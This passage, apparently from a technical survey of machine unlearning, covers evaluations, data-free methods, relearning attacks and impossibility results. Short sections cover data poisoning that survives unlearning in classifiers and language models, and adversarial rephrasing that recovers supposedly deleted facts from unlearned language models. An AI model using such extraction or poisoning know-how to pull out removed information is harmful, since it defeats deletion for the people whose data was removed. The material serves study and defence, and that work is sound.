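Poisoned data provide a different test, because the tester knows what effect they should have on the model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers and language models on data that included poisoned examples, then used several approximate methods to unlearn exactly those examples. Retraining without the examples removes their effect, but the approximate methods generally failed to remove it, even with a fairly large computing budget.

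Some of the poisoned examples reduced the model's general accuracy, and others changed its answers to particular inputs. For a third kind, the researchers added random noise to some training images and kept a copy of the noise. Training on such an image makes the model's response to small changes in the image correlate slightly with the noise. In a model not trained on the noise, any such correlation is due to chance. The tester can therefore look for leftover influence without training hundreds of models for comparison, but has to add the noise before training starts.

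These results are a serious problem for a common use of unlearning, which is removing harmful behaviour after a developer discovers poisoned examples. Normal accuracy on the forget set doesn't show that the behaviour is gone.

### Forgetting a category by changing one number

When the forget set is a whole category, a method can achieve the right accuracy by changing almost nothing. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each category k,

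z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k,

where φ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute for the image x. The bias b_k is a single number that raises or lowers the score for every image. Subtracting 15 from it divides the odds of that category, relative to any other, by about 3.3 million.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, subtracted 15 from the deleted category's output bias in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on that category fell from 93.2% to 0, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 95.5% to 96.1%, because the model no longer mistook their images for the deleted category. By the usual measures of accuracy and speed, this is almost perfect unlearning. But the network kept every feature it had learned from the deleted images, and adding 15 back to the bias would fully restore the original model.

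An unusually low bias can also reveal which category the developer deleted, so Zheng and colleagues propose measures that favour methods whose biases look similar for deleted and retained categories. However, they show that training on only the retained data tends to lower the deleted category's bias, because each training example lowers the biases of the categories it does not belong to. A retrained model that still has an output for the deleted category may therefore have a low bias for that category too. The measures can help developers choose methods that hide which category was deleted, but a better score does not necessarily mean a closer match to retraining.

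### Leakage about the retained data

Deleting some people's data can make it easier to identify the people whose data remain. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing membership attack to ResNet-18 models before and after full retraining. On CIFAR-10, the share of retained images that the attack correctly identified as training data rose from 80% to 91%. On three other image datasets, it rose by 7 to 11 points.

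These percentages do not measure how often the attack mistook unseen images for training data. If it also made that mistake more often after retraining, part of the increase would not be a real gain in accuracy.

Their own attack is more convincing on this point, because it has to sort examples into deleted, retained and never seen, which it does by comparing the predictions of the old and new models. It was right 95.6% of the time against a sharded SISA system trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. SISA is an exact unlearning method, but the guarantee of exact unlearning does not cover an attacker who also has the old model. Anyone who saved the old model's predictions can look for the examples whose predictions changed most.

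Fu and colleagues tested three defences: publishing only the predicted label, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and differential privacy. All three weakened the attack, and dropout gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

### Recovering answers from a language model

Researchers usually test unlearning in language models with plain questions about the deleted text. A model may answer these much as a retrained model would and still reveal the deleted information in response to other questions.

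In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst applied six unlearning methods to the same model. Microsoft Research summarised the work in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026). The model was a Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors. Four of the methods change the model's weights, and the other two work through the prompt instead.

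The two prompt-based methods did poorly on forget quality, TOFU's statistical measure of similarity to a retrained model. They scored 0.27 and 0.41 when two authors were deleted, but 0.006 or less when 20 were deleted. Three of the other four methods stayed above 0.9 throughout.

The researchers then tested the four weight-changing methods on 40 questions about two deleted authors. A second language model rephrased each question in eight adversarial styles and revised the attempts that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

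| Model | Forget quality, two authors deleted | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also trains on plausible wrong answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU, which disrupts the model's internal features | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The best method reduced recovery by less than 15 percentage points, and the method with almost perfect forget quality reduced it slightly less. With only 40 questions, a statistical test can easily miss a difference. But three of the methods also had forget quality above 0.94 with 400 questions, so the small number of questions probably doesn't fully explain the high scores.

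The recovery rates may overstate how much the models remembered. A person checked ten of the automatic judge's decisions and found three errors. The judge had counted two wrong answers as recoveries and missed one real recovery. A model that never saw the authors might also guess some answers, especially over several attempts, so the rates should be compared with a retrained model's rate, which may be above zero. Translating the plain questions into seven other languages recovered little, with only 33 of 1,116 responses passing the threshold, although this test used a different measure based on word overlap.

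Research on removing dangerous knowledge supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available language models that had undergone unlearning to remove information useful for cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is weaker evidence about deleting particular training records, because those methods aim to suppress a topic.

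### The same weights, with or without the example

All these tests examine a finished model, which is not enough to prove that a developer unlearned anything. Suppose a model is the mean of the records 3, 5 and 7, so its value is 5. Deleting the record 5 and retraining on 3 and 7 gives 5 again. A developer who ignored the deletion request would therefore have the same model as one who retrained correctly.

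Different records can also produce the same gradient step. In the earlier regression, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the loss has a slope of −21 on both (3,7) and (7,3), so training on either one moves w to 2.1. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) extend this idea to neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They replace batches that contain a certain record with batches that don't, but that have almost the same gradient. A developer can therefore take a model that trained on the record and construct a plausible training history that omits it.

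"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. This agrees with the definition of exact unlearning, which compares distributions of models. A single set of weights could have come from either retraining or the unlearning method. The NeurIPS evaluation partly avoids this problem by running both procedures hundreds of times, but someone who asks a company to delete their data has only one model to check.

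The argument does not make tests useless. If a model recites a deleted phone number that appears nowhere else, unlearning has almost certainly failed.

However, a dishonest developer can aim to pass the tests. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that changing only a model's answers deceived output-based checks about 97% of the time. They propose comparing the internal features of the original and unlearned models instead. Their check looks for features that changed more on the forget set than on similar retained examples, according to at least two of four measures. It was right in 98.9% of cases where a category was deleted and 94.9% of cases where individual examples were deleted, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

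This makes deception harder, but the check detects change rather than the removal of influence, so a developer might pass it by altering the features of the deleted examples without making the model equivalent to a retrained one. The check may also reject a correctly retrained model if the deleted example had almost no effect on the original, because retraining may then change very little. The auditor needs both models and a trustworthy way to observe their internal features.

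An auditor can get stronger evidence by checking the procedure itself, for example by repeating a replay. But developers can construct false training histories, so the auditor also needs a reason to trust the original log, such as an independent party having recorded it during training.

### Exact and approximate methods compared

*Deep Unlearn* does not include a rigorous comparison with exact methods, but its results can be compared loosely with those from the earlier experiments. The datasets and networks differ, so the figures below are only a rough guide.

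| Method | Accuracy | Computation for a deletion | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The standard | 100% | The model never used the forget set |
| SISA with 20 shards | Under 2 points lower on simple tasks, 19 points lower on ImageNet | About 5% for one record, nearly 100% for many scattered records | The result is equivalent to a retrained SISA system |
| Certified noisy fine-tuning | Low on CIFAR-10 for networks trained from scratch, 85% with fixed pretrained features | 56–90% of retraining to the same accuracy | A proved (ε, δ) bound, if the noise is large enough |
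| Heuristic fine-tuning | 1 point lower on CIFAR-100 test images | 19%, plus the search for settings | The tests tried so far found little difference |

Which method takes the least computation depends on the number of deletions. Cadet's team deleted 4,250 images from CIFAR-100 at once. With 20 shards, that is more than 200 deletions per shard, so SISA would have to retrain every shard, while heuristic fine-tuning took about a fifth as long as retraining. But fine-tuning trains on the retained data however few images the developer deletes. Because it uses 19% of the computation of retraining, it takes less than 20-shard SISA only when a batch contains about five or more requests.

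The approximate methods' advantage shrinks further if the developer needs evidence that a particular deletion worked. A per-example test requires many retrained models, and one of them would already be the model the developer wanted. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that developers could test a method thoroughly once and then reuse it, provided that its performance doesn't change unexpectedly on new forget sets or datasets. Current evidence gives limited support for such reuse, since some of the competition's best methods did poorly on a second dataset and *Deep Unlearn* tested only random deletions of 10% of the data. An exact method doesn't need testing on each forget set, because its guarantee follows from the procedure, as long as the developer carries it out correctly.

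## What can be done when the training data are no longer available?

A developer who has lost the retained data can still try to unlearn using images generated from the model, an estimate of the missing Hessian, a similar dataset, or the model's own predictions. Some of these substitutes come within a few percentage points of methods that use the real data. Proving that the result is close to a retrained model is much harder, because the proof depends on how well the substitute matches the lost data, which nobody can check.

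### Why the data may be missing

An organisation may delete old training data to save space or to follow its retention policy. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually never had the data, because the developer publishes the parameters but rarely the full training set. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) add in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* that some providers offer datasets only for a limited time or charge for each use, and that public datasets can disappear. They warn that without an unlearning method that works in these conditions, a company might have to withdraw the whole model to comply with a deletion request.

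Researchers use the term "zero-shot unlearning" in two ways. Chundawat and colleagues use it for a procedure that receives the model and the names of the categories to forget, but no training examples. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* uses it for a procedure that also receives the forget set, which makes it forget-only unlearning.

### Generating images from the model

Chundawat and colleagues first tried to replace the missing images with optimised noise. Suppose an image classifier has to forget cats. For each retained category, such as dogs, the developer starts with random pixels and adjusts them over 400 steps until the model confidently classifies the result as a dog. For cats, the developer instead adjusts the pixels to maximise the loss for the label "cat". Training on both kinds of noise is meant to disrupt what the model learned about cats and preserve the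 rest.

This worked badly on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the retained categories fell from 84% to 20%. An image that the model confidently classifies as a dog may look nothing like a dog, so training on it does little to preserve how the model responds to images of real dogs.

Their second method, gated knowledge transfer, trains a new network, the student, from random weights, with the original model as its teacher. A third network, the generator, turns random numbers into images and learns to produce those on which the teacher's and student's predictions differ most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The student then learns to match the teacher's predictions and some of its internal activity on those images. The generator takes one training step for every ten the student takes.

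A filter between the generator and the student blocks information about the deleted category, here "cat". An image reaches the student only if the teacher assigns "cat" a probability below 1%. With ten categories, an untrained network assigns each a probability of about 10%, so the threshold has to be below 10%. A threshold of 50% let information about the deleted category through. At 10%, the generator eventually stopped producing images that passed the filter.

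The table compares both methods with others that use training data. All of them removed one category from the same type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Uses training data | Accuracy on retained categories | Accuracy on deleted category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 84.1% | 87.5% |
| Retrained model | Yes | 85.7% | 0% |
| Bad Teacher | Yes | 83.7% | 5.6% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | Yes | 83.5% | 0% |
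| Fisher forgetting | Yes | 7.6% | 0% |
| Optimised noise | No | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| Gated knowledge transfer | No | 82.0% | 0% |

Gated knowledge transfer came within 4 points of retraining here, but it was much less reliable on other networks. With a small ResNet, it reached 57% on the retained categories of CIFAR-10, compared with 86% for retraining, and 39% on the house numbers of SVHN, compared with 94%.

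The results also depend on stopping at the right time. Once the student has learned the retained categories, it differs from the teacher mostly on the deleted one, so the generator produces images with faint traces of that category. In one test on MNIST, accuracy on the deleted digit rose sharply after about 250 rounds of training. Chundawat and colleagues report results from the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the retained data among those with zero accuracy on the deleted category. Finding that checkpoint requires real examples of both the retained and deleted categories, so a developer with no data might get considerably worse results.

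Gated knowledge transfer can only remove whole categories, because its filter relies on the probability the teacher assigns to a category. The filter cannot identify what the teacher learned from one person's photograph. Later work has tried other substitutes for the retained data. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025), for example, uses adversarial examples to try to prevent damage to the rest of the model.

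### Estimating the missing Hessian

For a linear classifier, the Newton update ŵ + H_R⁻¹g_F needs the retained data only to compute their Hessian, H_R. Ahmed and colleagues estimate H_R from the model and the forget set.

If the parameters move from ŵ by a small amount v, the loss on the retained data changes by approximately

ΔL_R(v) ≈ −g_Fᵀv + ½ vᵀH_R v.

The developer could solve for H_R by measuring this change for many random values of v. Because the retained data are not available, Ahmed and colleagues instead measure the change in the loss on the forget set. They then look for the matrix without negative curvature that best fits the equation across several hundred random values of v.

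They prove that the estimate is close to H_R if the two changes in loss are always close. If the changes never differ by more than η, the size of the error in a d-by-d Hessian is at most 2η√d/(d + 2). But a developer needs the retained data to measure η.

In the regression example, at w = 29/14, the retained points (1,2) and (2,3) have a curvature of 5, and the deleted point (3,7) has a curvature of 9. The slopes of the two losses are equal and opposite, so their effects cancel when the developer averages over equally many moves in each direction, leaving only the curvature of the deleted point. With enough random moves, the substitution therefore makes the method estimate H_R as 9 instead of 5 and move w to 1.81 instead of the retrained value of 1.6.

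For a quadratic loss, the method effectively uses the forget set's curvature in place of the retained data's, and the developer has to rescale it if the two sets differ in size. This is reasonable when the forget set is a large random sample, but not when it is one unusual record or a whole category. The model and the forget set alone do not determine the retained data's curvature. Radić and colleagues examine the limits of forget-only unlearning more generally.

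Ahmed and colleagues tested random forget sets, using a linear classifier on features from a fixed ResNet-18. When they deleted 10% of CIFAR-10, their method reached 70% test accuracy, compared with 72% for retraining. Four other source-free methods did much worse. Gradient ascent, an adversarial method and Just-in-Time unlearning each reached 52%, and random relabelling reached 21%. Just-in-Time unlearning trains the model to give stable outputs on slightly altered copies of each deleted example.

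The method matched retraining when 5% of the data were deleted, but at 15% its test accuracy was 59%, compared with 73% for retraining. Increasing the number of random moves from 500 to 1,000 closed the 2-point gap when 10% were deleted, while reducing it to 250 widened the gap to 15 points.

These accuracies mainly measure how much the update damaged the classifier. The retrained classifier was right on 72% of the deleted images and 74% of the retained ones, so a linear classifier evidently memorises little about individual images. An update that changed almost nothing would probably have scored well too.

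Ahmed and colleagues also applied the method to a ResNet-18 whose last few layers they had replaced with a linear approximation, as in mixed-privacy forgetting. After they deleted 10% of CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 63.3% for the same update with the real Hessian and 63.7% for retraining.

### A certificate from surrogate data

Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, compute the Hessian from surrogate data. If the original dataset had n records and the forget set has m, the estimate of the retained data's average Hessian is

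Ĥ_R = (nH_S − mH_F)/(n − m),

where H_S and H_F are the average Hessians of the surrogate data and the forget set. The developer then takes a Newton step with this estimate and adds Gaussian noise.

Suppose the surrogate data in the regression example have x-values of 1, 2 and 4. Their total curvature is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21, and subtracting 9 for the deleted point leaves 12. The Newton step moves w from 2.07 to 1.875, so the noise has to hide an error of 0.275.

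The size of the possible error depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of the original and surrogate data. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the original images are half cats and half dogs, and the surrogate images are 60% cats but otherwise the same, the distance is 0.1.

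When the two datasets have the same size, the unlearned parameters are at most

Δ = Δ₀ + 2βmn · TV · ‖g_F‖ / (λn − βm)²

away from the retrained ones. Δ₀ is the bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for a Newton step with the real Hessian, g_F is now the average gradient on the forget set, and λ and β are the smallest and largest curvatures of the loss. The noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of

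σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

In the earlier example of 100 deletions from 100,000 records, with λ = 0.1, using the real Hessian gave an error of at most 0.002 and required noise of about 0.01 per parameter. With surrogate data at a distance of 0.1, and β and the gradient's length both equal to 1, the bound rises to about 0.022 and the noise to about 0.11. Larger datasets also help less with surrogate data. With ten times as many records and the same 100 deletions, Δ₀ falls by a factor of 100, but the surrogate term falls only by a factor of about 10.

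The proof assumes a strongly convex loss whose slope and curvature are bounded and whose curvature changes at a limited rate. It also assumes that training reached the minimum, that both datasets are large, and that the developer knows the distance between the datasets. Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption unless the developer linearises them.

### When the distance is only an estimate

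Without the original data, the developer cannot compute the total variation distance (TV) directly. Basaran and colleagues instead estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which gives an upper bound on TV of √(1 − e^{−KL}).

They estimate the divergence in two parts. To compare how labels depend on inputs, they train a second classifier on the surrogate data and compare its predictions with the original classifier's. To compare the inputs themselves, they use the original classifier to generate 1,000 synthetic inputs meant to resemble its training data. Another network then learns to distinguish these from the surrogate data, and its scores give an estimate of the divergence. If this network misses some differences, the estimate can be too low.

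If the error bound is estimated too low, the method adds too little noise and the stated certificate no longer holds. If the true error bound is twice the estimated one, the real ε is roughly twice the stated one. In an experiment on artificial data where the exact distance was known, the correct bound was 0.23 and the average estimate was 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.12. An estimate one standard deviation below the average would be 0.09, less than half the correct value. With the original data, the bound was only 0.02.

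Basaran and colleagues list δ = 1 for their experiments, and any two procedures satisfy the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning at that value. They write ε as 5e^3, which probably means 5,000. If so, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would need about 36,000 times as much noise. The reported accuracies, which look excellent, were obtained without that added noise. When the developer used USPS, a set of handwritten postal digits, as surrogate data for MNIST, or the reverse, test accuracy was within 1 point of the same method with the original data.

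They also set the curvature limits by hand, with a minimum of 1.01 and a maximum of 1, which no loss can satisfy. They acknowledge that tuning these constants may make the certificates approximate. None of this affects the theorem, but the experiments don't show how accurate a model with a meaningful certificate would be.

### Using a language model's own predictions

For language models, *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) takes a substitute for the missing training data from the forget passages themselves. These passages mix specific details, such as names and dates, with ordinary language that the model should keep. The details tend to be harder to predict, so the model usually gives them lower probabilities than the surrounding words, even after memorising the passage.

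SHRED runs the original model over each passage and records the probability of every token, which is a word or part of a word. It skips the first few tokens because they are hard to predict with so little context. It then selects the least probable half of the remaining tokens to be forgotten.

At each selected position, the training target is the model's original prediction with the memorised token removed and the other probabilities scaled up. Suppose the model is predicting a birth month and gives June 60% probability, March and August 10% each, and other words 20%. If June is the month to forget, the target becomes 25% each for March and August and 50% for the other words. At the other positions, the target is the original prediction. Training on these positions preserves ordinary language ability, which most other methods preserve by training on retained text. A stronger version also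 removes other likely tokens at the selected positions, so that the model does not give the same information in different words.

On the Harry Potter task of the MUSE benchmark, SHRED kept slightly more knowledge of the retained text than several methods that trained on it.

| Method | Uses retained text | Knowledge of forget text | Knowledge of retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 59 | 67 |
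| Retrained model | Yes | 29 | 75 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 3 | 20 |
| Ascent with descent | Yes | 22 | 37 |
| NPO with a retain term | Yes | 25 | 45 |
| SimNPO with a retain term | Yes | 30 | 51 |
| SHRED | No | 24 | 52 |

The comparison may make SHRED look better than it is, because some of these methods can do better with other settings. In the tests by Di Gennaro and colleagues, NPO with a retain term scored 68 for retained text on the same task. On the MUSE news task, SHRED scored 39 for retained knowledge, while a retrained model scored 55.

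SHRED's results on TOFU also differ from retraining, even though its overall score of 0.66 was close to the retrained model's 0.61. The score for knowledge of the retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74, while the score for real authors rose from 0.07 to 0.25. Hu and colleagues suggest that SHRED restored general knowledge that training on the fictitious authors had suppressed. This may make the model more useful, but retraining on the remaining authors would not have had the same effect.

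Stopping at the right time matters less for SHRED than for gradient ascent. On TOFU, SHRED's general performance stayed within 0.02 of the same level for tens of thousands of extra training steps. The developer still has to choose between the two versions and decide what share of positions to change.

To test how much information remained, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on 40 of the 400 deleted question-and-answer pairs. The score for knowledge of all 400 pairs rose by 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. It rose by only 0.05 for a retrained model, so SHRED had removed more than the other two methods but probably not everything.

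### Restoring a forgotten category without data

Someone without the training data may still be able to reverse unlearning. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) restored deleted categories in image classifiers without using any images. Their method needs the unlearned model's weights and the identity of the deleted category.

The attacker generates random lists of the features that a network's earlier layers pass to its last layer, then classifies them with the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the attacker collects 500,000 lists for each retained category, keeps the 500 most confidently classified lists with their labels, and relabels the 500 least confidently classified ones as the deleted category. The attacker then trains only the last layer on these examples.

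The uncertain examples are useful because real images of the deleted category often produce uncertain predictions too. Models unlearned with Bad Teacher had an average confidence of 26% when they assigned images of the deleted category to another category, compared with 96% when they correctly classified images of the retained categories.

On one graphics processor, generating and selecting the examples took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 3 to 13 minutes for CIFAR-100. Training the last layer takes some additional time, but the earlier layers stay fixed. In one case, accuracy on the deleted category rose from 0% to 99.8%. The table shows averages over the ten categories of CIFAR-10, each deleted from a separate ResNet-18.

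| Unlearning method | Deleted category, before relearning | Deleted category, after relearning | Retained categories, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 33% | 95%, 92% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 32% | 95%, 93% |
| Ascent with descent | 0% | 23% | 89%, 86% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33% | 94%, 91% |
| SalUn | 8% | 81% | 94%, 90% |
| DELETE, a teacher–student method | 0% | 95% | 95%, 91% |
| Bad Teacher | 1% | 96% | 92%, 88% |

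The retrained models had never trained on the deleted category, but the attack still raised their accuracy on it to 33%. Features learned from other categories can help distinguish a new one, so recovery alone does not prove that a model retained information from the original images. The much higher accuracies for SalUn, DELETE and Bad Teacher are stronger evidence that these methods had mainly changed the last layer.

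All the approximate methods in the table had access to real training data, so having the data does not guarantee deep forgetting. A method can also do well on one dataset and poorly on another. SCRUB matched the retrained models on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the attack restored accuracy to 75% after SCRUB and 47% after retraining.

The recovery rates may be somewhat too high for an attacker with no data, because Dehghani and colleagues used a held-out validation set to choose the best version of each relearned model. The attack was also less reliable when they deleted several categories together, and with five CIFAR-100 categories deleted, it recovered nothing from models unlearned with SCRUB or DELETE. The attack uses only the features that reach the last layer, so it could miss information in earlier layers.

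## Can a model forget without stored information about the data it keeps?

A model cannot always forget without stored information about the data it keeps. A forget-only procedure receives just the trained model and the forget set, and training may have discarded information needed for the deletion. Radić and colleagues proved that this makes forget-only unlearning impossible for several standard learning methods. They also calculated how much a model would have to store about its training data to make it possible.

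### Two datasets with the same model

Suppose a classifier labels every number at or above a threshold as positive, and training sets the threshold at the smallest positive example.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 10, 11, 50 | 10, 40, 50 |
| Trained model | 10 | 10 |
| Model retrained without the example 10 | 11 | 40 |

As in the earlier example of the mean, a forget-only procedure receives the same input for both datasets: the model 10 and the forget set {10}. However much computation it uses, it must give the same answer for both or choose at random with the same probabilities. If it always answers 11, it is wrong for dataset B. If it chooses between 11 and 40 with equal probability, it is wrong half the time for each dataset.

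### Why noise does not solve the problem

Approximate unlearning requires only similar probabilities, so a developer might try to hide the difference between 11 and 40 by adding noise. Radić and colleagues limit this noise by requiring that an empty deletion request leave the model almost unchanged.

Suppose an empty request leaves the threshold unchanged 99% of the time. The certificate's reference, the result of applying an empty request to the retrained model, is then 11 for dataset A and 40 for dataset B, each with a probability of at least 99%. The forget-only procedure has the same output distribution in both cases, and its probabilities for 11 and 40 sum to at most 1, so at least one of them is 50% or less.

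If that answer is 11, the procedure misses it at least 50% of the time on dataset A, while the reference misses it at most 1% of the time. So e^ε must be at least 50, which makes ε at least 3.9. A δ of 0.00001 barely changes this. To reach ε = 1, the procedure would have to change the model in at least 18% of empty requests.

More datasets make the problem worse. If 1,000 datasets produce the same model but require 1,000 different models after the deletion, the unlearning method outputs at least one of those with a probability of 0.1% or less. At ε = 1, a request to delete nothing would then have to change the model at least 99.7% of the time.

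The general theorem covers any N datasets that contain the same forget set, produce the same model before the deletion, and produce retrained models at least a distance Δ apart after it. Draw a region of radius less than Δ/2 around each retrained model. These regions do not overlap, so the procedure has to divide one unit of probability among them. Let u be an upper limit on the probability that the reference falls outside its own region. For (ε, δ)-unlearning with δ = 0, this gives

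ε ≥ log N + log(1 − u) and ε ≥ log((N − 1)/N) − log u.

Radić and colleagues prove a version for Rényi divergence, and another for datasets whose trained models have only nearly the same distribution.

### Medians and support vector machines

The median of a dataset has the same problem. Suppose one dataset has three values of −100 and four of 0, and another has four values of 0 and three of 100. Both have a median of 0. Deleting two zeros from each changes the medians to −100 and 100.

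A single deletion is enough for a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. In the version that Radić and colleagues study, the boundary passes through the origin, and the model is a vector w at right angles to it. Consider two datasets that share the positive point (0.1, 0):

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
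| Other positive point | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Negative point | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| Trained model w | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Model retrained without (0.1, 0) | (5, 5) | (5, −5) |

The retrained models are 10 apart. Dividing all the coordinates by 10 puts the models 100 apart, and dividing by larger numbers can put them as far apart as we like. A procedure that adds a fixed amount of noise therefore can't guarantee any finite ε for all datasets.

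This conclusion depends partly on how the model stores the boundary. If it stores only the direction of w, the two answers are never more than about 1.4 apart in this example, so enough noise can give a finite ε. But the two boundaries are still at right angles, and noise large enough to hide that difference would ruin the classifier.

Radić and colleagues also prove a more general result for learners that minimise the number of training errors. It applies whenever a limited number of labelled examples can single out any classifier in the class. For thresholds, two examples are enough, since "9 is negative" and "10 is positive" leave only the threshold 10. If the forget set contains three copies of each, and the retained data are "39 is negative" and "40 is positive", the trained threshold is 10. It would also be 10 if the retained data were "69 is negative" and "70 is positive", so the trained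 model is not enough to determine which threshold retraining would give. However, this construction deletes six of the eight examples, a much larger share than in most real requests.

### How much would the model have to remember?

A model that contained a copy of its training set could support any deletion, so the impossibility depends on what training discards. Radić and colleagues measure what the model keeps by the mutual information between the model and the dataset, which is the number of bits someone learns about the dataset by seeing the model.

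Suppose a million possible points are divided into 1,000 consecutive blocks of 1,000, and each block contains one training example at a random position. The examples in the first 99 blocks are negative and the rest are positive. The smallest positive example is in block 100 and has 1,000 equally likely positions, so the ordinary model contains log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information about the data.

Now suppose people can delete up to 100 examples. Deleting the smallest positive example moves the threshold to the example in block 101, deleting the smallest two moves it to block 102, and so on up to block 200. Nobody knows which request will come, so the model must contain enough information to handle all of them. Each of the 100 new thresholds adds another 10 bits, for a total of about 1,000.

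In general, with N possible points, n examples and deletion requests of up to m examples, the model needs about m · log₂(N/n) bits, minus an allowance for errors. The proof counts only the new information in each answer, because many requests lead to the same next threshold. In this example, a procedure that may return the wrong threshold 1% of the time needs about 980 bits, and one that may be wrong 10% of the time needs about 850.

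A developer can come close to this limit by storing the 101 smallest positive examples, since at least one of them will remain after any 100 deletions. But a single threshold cannot hold this list, so the model has to store more than the threshold. After 100 deletions, the list may contain only one example, and refilling it would require retained data.

Even with a convex loss, a model may need stored information about the remaining data to forget an example exactly. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, is an example. Suppose a category has equal numbers of examples labelled +1 and −1, so its fitted coefficient is 0. With a penalty of strength 1, deleting one +1 example changes the coefficient to −1/2 if there was one example of each label, −1/4 if there were two, and −1/6 if there were three. The correct value can't be determined from the original coefficient alone. Radić and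 colleagues build a dataset of such categories, in which all the coefficients are 0 and contain no information about the counts. With 8,000 examples, exact forget-only unlearning would need about 1,600 bits of stored information. Cao and Yang's method of stored sums avoids the problem because it keeps the counts.

### Choosing a different learner

Some of this burden comes from the rule that picks the smallest positive example. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) describes a threshold learner based on binary search that needs much less storage if some threshold fits all the data.

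Suppose the learner tries the thresholds 50, 25, 12 and 6 in turn and stops at the first that makes no errors. It chooses 6 for both datasets from the start of this section. The developer also stores how many examples each rejected threshold gets wrong. For 50, 25 and 12, these counts are 2, 2 and 2 for dataset A, but 2, 1 and 1 for dataset B.

Deleting the example 10 reduces every count by one. For dataset A, all three counts are still above zero, so the threshold stays at 6. For dataset B, the count for 25 falls to zero, so 25 becomes the new threshold. Retraining with binary search would give the same thresholds.

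With a million possible points and 1,000 examples, there are about 20 thresholds to try and each count takes about 10 bits, so the developer can handle any number of deletions by storing roughly 200 bits. The 1,000-bit requirement applies only to the learner that picks the smallest positive example.

A better learner can't always reduce the storage that unlearning needs. Ghazi and colleagues prove that when exactly one of the possible points is positive and the learner has to find it, any exact unlearning method needs storage proportional to the number of possible points.

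### How much storage does any method need?

In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) study how much information a developer must store, inside or outside the model, to support unlearning. They mainly consider the task of deciding whether any classifier in a given class fits all the examples that remain after deletion, which is simpler than training.

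It is easy to check whether a threshold fits the data if examples are only added, never deleted. The developer keeps the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, and a threshold fits if the negative one is smaller. Deletions make the task much harder. Suppose there are positive examples at 1, 3 and 5, and negative examples at some of the points 2, 4 and 6. If 1 and 3 are deleted, a threshold fits only if there is no negative example at 6. Once we know whether there is an example at 6, we can find out whether there is one at 4 by considering a request that instead deletes 1 and any example at 6. A similar request shows whether there is an example at 2.

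The saved information must be enough to answer each of these possible requests correctly, so it has to distinguish all eight combinations of negative examples, which takes three bits. With 1,000 uncertain points instead of three, it takes 1,000 bits, so storage grows in proportion to the dataset.

The eluder dimension extends this argument to other classes of classifier. It is the length of the longest sequence of labelled points in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. For thresholds, knowing that 1 is negative does not determine the label of 2, knowing that 1 and 2 are negative does not determine the label of 3, and so on. With a million possible points, the eluder dimension is therefore about a million. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that any method needs storage of at least the order of

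min(n, eluder dimension)

bits for the worst dataset of n examples. This holds for approximate unlearning too, if ε is at most 1 and δ is a constant below 1/2. They leave open whether storage close to the eluder dimension is always enough.

Thresholds are among the easiest classifiers to learn. Their VC dimension, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way, is only 1. A class can therefore be easy to learn and still need storage proportional to the dataset's size to support deletion.

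### Tickets and limits on deletions

Ghazi and colleagues propose dividing the stored information among users. During training, each user receives a ticket, a small and possibly encrypted file that they return when they request deletion.

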